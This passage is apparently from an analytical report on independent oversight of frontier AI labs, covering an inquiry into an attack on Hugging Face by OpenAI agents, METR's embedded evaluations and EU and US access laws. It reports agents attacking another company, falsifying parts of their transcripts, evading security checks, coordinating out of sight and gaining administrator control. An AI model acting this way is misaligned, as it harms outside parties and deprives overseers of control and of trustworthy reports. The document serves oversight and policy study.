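Some of the remaining gaps exist because OpenAI withheld information. It redacted details of how it had trained and used the research model, citing intellectual property. For the same reason, it allowed the investigators to publish only thirty excerpts from the raw chains of thought, although their private report to OpenAI contained over 100. They paraphrased others, but readers cannot compare the paraphrases with the originals, and the investigators were unsure what some of the originals meant.

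OpenAI's report discloses a little about training, describing the research model as trained for abilities that include persistence and collaboration among agents. OpenAI is the only source for this, because the investigators could not examine the role of training and did not see the report before publication.

The choice of dates left out other evidence. Agents in training runs had begun leaving one another notes in May. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI moved its agents to a fresh installation of the service they had used as a message board. OpenAI told the investigators that the move had erased the earlier messages, but its own report says the company preserved the old installation's storage when taking it offline, so those messages may still exist. The investigators saw one transcript from before the move and accepted OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

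The investigators also could not examine what OpenAI's staff had known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the company missed several signs or did not act on them. According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they did not need to stop it. Studying the model could not have revealed what staff knew. The public has OpenAI's account, but the investigators had no mandate to check it against the company's internal messages.

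One smaller gap shows how an investigation's scope limits what it can establish. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main attack coordinators the investigators had identified. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, but do not know why. OpenAI's system logs might well contain the answer. The attack might have gone further if the agents had kept running, so an overseer would want to know whether a safeguard stopped them or they stopped by accident.

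### Too many records for people to read

Other gaps would have remained even if OpenAI had withheld nothing. Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Suppose the average was only one million, or about 750,000 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need over 30 years to finish 1,300 transcripts.

The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. On the first visit OpenAI let them process 40 million tokens a minute, and by the third it had raised the limit to 400 million. Sol searched every transcript for a dozen kinds of behaviour, and the investigators read some of the passages it picked out. Sol also wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which they found hard to follow and which often did not highlight the most important findings.

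Sol made serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also described nonexistent differences between two datasets. Its searches for falsified entries found 96 affected transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, but missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. All the falsifications found were small tests and easy to recognise. The investigators could not rule out others that were better hidden.

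Sol was also too lenient. One agent had submitted a malicious change, with a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face project. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, because other agents had approved it.

Other copies of Sol made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. Here the oversight gap does come from mechanistic opacity, that of the investigators' own tool. As Smith and colleagues explained, nobody has a trustworthy deception detector, so nobody can certify that an AI analyst is honest.

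Two partial remedies do not depend on such a detector. A model from another company could repeat the searches, and people could read a random sample of transcripts in full to estimate how much both models miss. The second model might share some of Sol's weaknesses, but it would have less in common with the agents. OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model process its confidential chains of thought, which it might well refuse to do, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Most of the facts buried in these transcripts remain undiscovered, but more time and a second reader would uncover many of them.

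### Would interpretability have revealed the motives?

The findings about motive come from what the agents wrote, and there are some grounds for trusting it. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and a search found no attempts to manipulate their own chains of thought. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, which would give the models less reason to disguise it. But if few agents wrote about deceiving people, the idea may rarely have influenced them, or they may rarely have put it into words.

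Interpretability could have helped with some narrower questions. Researchers might have checked whether the research model represented the attack as forbidden even when an agent did not write this down, as Anthropic reported of Mythos 5. They might also have looked for signs that the model distinguished human reviewers from the automated grader. A clear result would have raised or lowered confidence in the written reasoning, but it would not have established the model's goals.

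To analyse the research model's activations, the investigators would have needed its weights. OpenAI reports that it moved them to restricted storage, so the analysis may still be possible. The transcripts do not include activations, but researchers could recompute them by feeding each transcript back into the model. The investigators would also have needed a sparse autoencoder or similar tool fitted to this model, and a way to check the tool's readings against the model's behaviour. Six days would hardly have been enough, even with the weights available from the start. Wijk and colleagues describe no interpretability work, by themselves or by OpenAI.

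A simpler experiment would probably have been more useful. The investigators could have restarted copies of the research model from the point where an agent was about to join the attack, adding one sentence to tell them that no grader would read their transcripts. If far fewer copies had then joined, that would have shown that worry about the grader was a cause of the attack, not just something the agents wrote about. In a second version, the investigators could have told the model that no other agents were taking part. Karvonen and colleagues edited prompts for the same purpose.

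This experiment requires only black-box access to the model, in a properly isolated environment. The investigators could have tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a result for Sol might not hold for a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI had good reason to lock the research model away after it had helped break into another company. But doing so prevented the most direct test of why the model had behaved as it did, and OpenAI could have planned a supervised exception for that test.

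### METR's proposal for finding root causes

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for a more thorough kind of inquiry. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by agents and to investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would ask what happened, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause.

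| What METR proposed | What the inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and reproducing the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
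| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The missing search of the training data matters most, because OpenAI's report gives a specific reason to suspect training. It states that the agents that set up the July message board had been trained during a period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access. If using the board helped agents finish their tasks, and OpenAI rewarded finished tasks, training may have taught the model to look for such a board. One of OpenAI's researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

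An investigator with the training records could test the first of these ideas. For each task *t*, let *R* be the reward that an agent received, and compare the averages:

*Δ*(*t*) = mean *R*(used the board) − mean *R*(did not use the board)

A positive *Δ* on many tasks would suggest that OpenAI had been accidentally rewarding use of the board. The comparison has to be within the same task, because agents usually turned to the board when a task was impossible, and those tasks would lower the average for board users. A positive *Δ* would not prove accidental reward, since more persistent agents might be better at both finding the board and finishing the task.

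This calculation doesn't require the weights or any interpretability tool, so anyone with the records could probably do it. If OpenAI has already done something like it, the company has withheld the result. Otherwise, the result is still undiscovered. Confirming the cause would require retraining without the relevant runs, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2, but this would cost much more, and only OpenAI has the model.

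### Objections to the terms

Critics of the inquiry accept that the investigators did good work but object to the conditions. They argue that three people, six days and seven questions were not enough for an incident of this size, especially when the questions left out its causes. They also consider it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Some refuse to call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite the same people next time. In their view, OpenAI got credit for outside scrutiny without submitting to much of it. One critic would prefer investigations like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that looks into plane crashes, with compulsory access after serious incidents.

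Wijk and colleagues say they accepted the terms because METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and does not want to discourage them from volunteering information about misbehaving models. They admit that knowing their work might lead developers to keep outsiders away from future incidents influenced "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their claims and conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data on request, and regard the inquiry as a strong precedent.

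The report is too unflattering to OpenAI for the critics' harshest reading to be right. It shows that hundreds of the company's agents cooperated in an attack that many of them recognised as wrong, and it details the inquiry's limits. Without an agreement, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's shorter account, which puts less emphasis on the agents' main motive. The investigators were therefore reasonable to accept the agreement.

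But their admission also supports the critics' main point. Concern about developers' reactions affected some of the investigators' decisions about the text, and readers cannot tell which ones or how. An inspector whom the company could not turn away would have had much less need to consider those reactions. Such an inspector could also have set the dates the investigation covered. Those dates excluded the weeks in May when agents began passing notes and 19 July, when agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's infrastructure.

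## METR inside the AI companies: access by agreement

METR had seen confidential material from OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. From February 2026 it ran a pilot in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta let it test their most capable internal models. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops and office space. These embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. The arrangements were voluntary, so METR could learn only what each company agreed to show it.

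### Four companies and one public report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the month beginning 16 February. Each company gave METR access to its best internal model, including the raw chains of thought. Each also shared confidential information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored it, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote a single public report.

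METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered the agents' means (their capabilities), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

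Access helped most with assessing an agent's means and opportunity, because outsiders have to use a model to test it and try to get past a company's safeguards to judge them. METR's *Updates* records that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Motive is harder to judge, because an agent's chain of thought may not reveal it.

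The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But each could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its own information, so readers can't know whether any company besides the four named joined and then left. The companies could also redact or anonymise confidential information. METR mentioned these changes only where it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

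METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The omissions are less damaging than they sound, since a careful author would leave out an indefensible claim about anyone. Avoiding comparisons does more harm, because a regulator with a small staff would want to know which company's safeguards to inspect first.

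However, METR does criticise companies in public. In its February risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as very low. In a May review of the section on that risk, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### Who controls publication

In September Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Another source pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

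Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

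Neither reply really contradicts the report. A company that can redact anything confidential has a good deal of control over an evaluator's report when nearly all the evidence is confidential, even if the company never approves the text. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. According to one source, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed by 8 October.

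Another dispute arose that month when OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had been dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

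Both explanations could be true, if the employees gave evaluators information that OpenAI's rules did not let them share. Outsiders cannot judge without seeing the messages and the rules. Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder, because evaluators can request a dataset only if they know it exists, and employees are often the people who can tell them.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

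Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced the agreement with METR. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It hoped instead to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Closing that gap would address corporate secrecy but not mechanistic opacity.

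The six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. The working conditions may be similar, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot end its examination by withdrawing from an agreement.

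According to Reuters, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. Other evaluators get less under a system of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
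| 2 | None named | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly dispute redactions |
| 3 | METR | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. Testing a new evaluator on a small job before trusting it with more secrets is reasonable. But an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to please Anthropic, and Anthropic can also block its reports during the trial period.

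### What the exclusion of architecture prevents

The METR agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The architecture is the design of the network, including how many layers it has, what each one computes and how they connect. Reuters describes architecture as off limits to METR, but an earlier version of the Reuters story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists "certain model architecture details" among the things that Anthropic can redact from METR's reports. If the earlier version is right, METR may be able to study the architecture but not publish those details.

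Even if METR cannot see the design at all, it should still be able to do much of its work, such as reading logs and incident records, interviewing staff and testing how the model behaves. Interpretability work would be affected more, because a researcher who trains a probe has to choose which activations to read. Anthropic could provide a tool that returns activations from numbered layers without explaining what the layers do, but METR would have to trust that the tool left nothing out.

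The design also affects how much an evaluator can learn from a chain of thought. If a network passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a word, it can do more reasoning that never appears in the text. METR could test for this ability by giving the model hard problems and forbidding it to write out any steps. Knowing the design would help METR judge whether the next model is likely to do more of its reasoning outside the text. Anthropic could answer a few specific questions about the design without disclosing all of it, and that would probably be enough for most risk assessments.

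### METR's November findings

On 5 November METR published a long investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to find and fix problems in each new model. METR began the investigation in August, before the October agreement, and conducted it on different terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

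METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose in the two periods:

*r* = (points per year since October 2025) ÷ (points per year before)

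METR estimated *r* at 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. From these figures alone, a reader could believe that research had hardly accelerated or that it had nearly tripled in speed.

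METR had much more information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, the blogger who wrote about Grok), quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, computing budgets, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive, and the interviews avoided certain topics. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

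What remained still included some new information. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR described three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement left out the uncertainty, though it was not false. In its *Review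 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, though ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as accepting that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and it applies even to a company with no interest in profit. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell which of them were necessary for safety.

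In the same report, METR notes that the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had anticipated this problem in September. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Financial auditors can vouch for accounts without publishing the ledgers because they have agreed rules for reading them. AI evaluators have no such rules, so other experts cannot check their reasoning when they publish a verdict without the evidence.

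The October agreement should allow METR to publish more. Its reported exclusions do not include training efficiency or computing budgets, so on a strict reading Anthropic could not remove that information from a report. Anthropic may read the agreement differently, since its announcement describes computing and training information as commercially sensitive. METR's first full report under the new terms will show how narrow the permitted redactions are in practice.

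### OpenAI's four contracts

METR continued to work with OpenAI after the Hugging Face inquiry. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring misaligned agents and had found new vulnerabilities. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

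| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control over themselves or their successors | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold information |
| Goodfire | Analysing models during training with interpretability tools | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
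| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive materials including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, depending on the task. Training code normally contains a network's design, so an assessor who receives it may learn more about OpenAI's architecture than METR is allowed to learn about Anthropic's.

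Goodfire's contract is the only one of the four that focuses on interpretability, and the public will benefit only from what Goodfire publishes.

Access to people is more restricted than access to files. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from this team on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property protection. These grounds could cover most of what a company would want to hide.

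NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes tighter restrictions. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it can have a substantive conversation with that employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for giving them formal statements about what they have learned informally.

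These terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it calls for outside evaluators without specifying their access.

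Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers will be able to judge how far to trust a finding of "no problem", though this right will not give Apollo any missing data.

### How the terms compare with proposed standards

Several groups had proposed standards by the time OpenAI signed. In September more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, permit timely publication and be open about limits on access. It also wanted evaluators to have access to infrastructure and code, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment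 at the company would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal that would open meeting notes and decision logs to auditors, grades audits by how much assurance they provide. The levels range from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. None of the 2026 agreements comes close to the highest level. Apollo has to rely partly on witnesses OpenAI selects, which would be a poor way to catch a dishonest company. METR has better access at Anthropic because it can use internal systems directly, but Anthropic still decides what those systems show a METR account.

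*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) separates three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it and time. Its highest access level combines white-box access with comprehensive information. These distinctions help show where each agreement is weak. The Hugging Face investigators had plenty of information but no access to the main model and very little time. METR's team at Anthropic has much better access to information, but if it cannot see the architecture at all, it falls short of the highest level. OpenAI's phrase "deep access" could describe any of these arrangements.

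### Independence, money and leaks

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though its *Featured Research* notes that companies have provided access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. In August, METR announced around $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. METR therefore doesn't depend financially on any one company's goodwill, but it cannot assess a company that refuses it access.

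Other evaluators also depend on the companies for money. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also work inside Anthropic, which will pay for the work. Yet by Anthropic's own criteria, an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A large firm like Accenture might meet these criteria even with Anthropic as a client, but a small company that sold evaluations to two or three developers could not. Anthropic says that in the long run funding should come from pooled or government sources. That would remove the financial pressure, but developers would still decide which evaluators to let in.

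Staffing has improved since the summer. The Hugging Face investigators had 18 person-days on site. METR's study of Anthropic's research used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks, or more than 130 person-days, and Apollo's team at OpenAI will have about two person-years. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Putting six people in each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord would take 36 of them, leaving few to develop new tests.

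The companies' fear of leaks makes this shortage worse. According to Reuters, measures under discussion include barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time and having company employees watch evaluators as they work. The companies have some reason to worry. METR disclosed two security incidents earlier in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A theft from an evaluator with access to several developers could expose secrets from all of them at once.

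Separate teams would reduce the damage from a leak but make it harder for one evaluator to notice that two companies have the same problem. The teams could still share findings that reveal no trade secrets. Having company staff watch the evaluators would harm oversight more, because an employee is unlikely to report a concern about the company while a colleague listens. Recording which files an evaluator opens would protect trade secrets nearly as well without deterring such reports, provided that conversations with staff stayed private.

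## Access required by law in the European Union and the United States

METR and the other evaluators inside the AI companies see only what the companies agree to show them. An access mandate would remove that choice by legally requiring developers to give a regulator, auditor or researcher specified materials or access. Few laws on frontier AI include such a mandate. Most require developers to publish or report information, which leaves developers to write the account themselves. An overseer needs a right of inspection to check that account.

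### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a full access mandate. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2026.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Commission's power to request documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Developers have to keep technical documentation about a model's architecture, training process and data. The Commission can therefore ask for the design details that Anthropic's agreement reportedly keeps from METR.

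Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this if the information already gathered is insufficient to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is a good reason to open such an investigation, but the Commission can open one without an alert.

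Article 92 mentions access through an API or other technical means, including source code, which left open how much of a model's internals an evaluator could examine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settled this in July. The Commission can ask for the weights, for access to the servers that host the model, and for the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using it, which presumably covers reading and altering activations and is therefore white-box access. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, or more. It can set minimum speeds too, so a company can't comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of queries.

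Another clause lets the Commission require the developer to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. Logs could show the developer the test questions, and it might then train its next model to pass them. METR's employees at Anthropic, by contrast, work on the company's laptops.

The EU powers give weaker access to staff and records. Neither article expressly lets the Commission interview staff. It would have to request training data and incident logs as information under Article 91, possibly without staff to tell it which records exist.

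Choosing independent experts is also difficult because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models got it through contracts with developers. METR and Apollo Research both have current agreements with OpenAI. When the European Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with the developer concerned, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because a strict bar would exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

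Under Article 78 of the Act, the Commission must protect trade secrets, and appointed experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain proper security. If the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to identify its business secrets and justify each claim. If the company doesn't, the Commission can treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a real secret where there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a week to object. The regulator therefore makes the final decision on redactions, which the company usually made under the voluntary agreements. But the July regulation does not require the results of an evaluation to be published, so the Commission could learn a great deal about a model while the public remained no better able to oversee it.

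A developer that refuses access, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, and no completed evaluation appears to be public, so we don't know how much access it will ask for or whether a developer will challenge the first request in court.

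### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the same duties another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta did not.

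Signatories promise to have independent external evaluators test a new model for systemic risks before release. A company is exempt if the model is similar to another already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and seriously but found no qualified evaluator. The second exemption is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but a company could use it to avoid outside testing for years if their number doesn't grow.

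After release, signatories to the Code also promise free access for a suitable number of outside evaluators, including access to the model's chain of thought and to a version with the fewest safeguards. But the developer chooses the evaluators and decides how many are enough. The Code makes outside testing normal, while the Commission's own power under Article 92 matters more when a company and its evaluators are too close.

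### State laws: mostly duties to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation and protects employees who report dangers. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the law gives nobody outside the company a right to see the model, the training records or the evidence behind the published framework.

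New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed its own frontier law, SB 315, in 2026, shortly before the first draft of a federal bill appeared. SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring independent audits, but only from 2028.

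Two bills introduced in California in 2025 dealt more with auditors than with access. SB 813, as introduced, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers that chose certification a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, through which people could report misconduct. In that form, neither bill gave auditors the right to enter a company without its consent. Such measures could still make audits more reliable once another law requires them.

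### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require inspection as well as publication. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, and a developer's duties grow with its size:

| Tier | Size over the past three years | Outside scrutiny |
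|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | An annual audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation of whether the safeguards are good enough |

At both levels, outsiders get access to the materials, records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The bill doesn't mention weights or training data, so an auditor might have to argue that they are necessary. Unlike the EU articles, the bill explicitly includes staff.

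The confidentiality rules differ between the tiers. A developer can forbid the annual auditor to take notes or copies and can insist that all reading happens on its premises. The Hugging Face investigators analysed 1,300 long transcripts, which would be almost impossible under those conditions. Restrictions on the licensed organisations must be "narrowly tailored", and the assessment report must describe every important limit on access. Developers can redact the public version, but federal and state law officers can challenge a redaction as too broad. A Commerce Department official then has 30 days to decide. Breaking these rules would cost up to $1 million per violation for each day that it continues.

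The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan began rewriting it after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and may go ahead without Obernolte. It cites a Politico report that the new version would require more incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets, so it could have cancelled the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead let stricter state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One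 AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), but the full text was not yet public at the end of that month. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

Until then, the only federal arrangement of this kind is the White House accord that six AI companies signed in September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord carries no penalty. It also does not specify what the auditor can access, so a company could show its auditor very little and still comply.

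### Would the law have exposed the Hugging Face attack?

Goyal and colleagues write that the attack by OpenAI's agents triggered no mandatory report, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. The statute lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
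- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three clearly don't fit, since nobody has reported an injury or damage on that scale. The fourth is less clear because it doesn't require harm. Some agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, and many tried to avoid automated security checks. Goyal and colleagues suggest that behaviour during an evaluation doesn't count, but the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception. ExploitGym tested whether agents could break into software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

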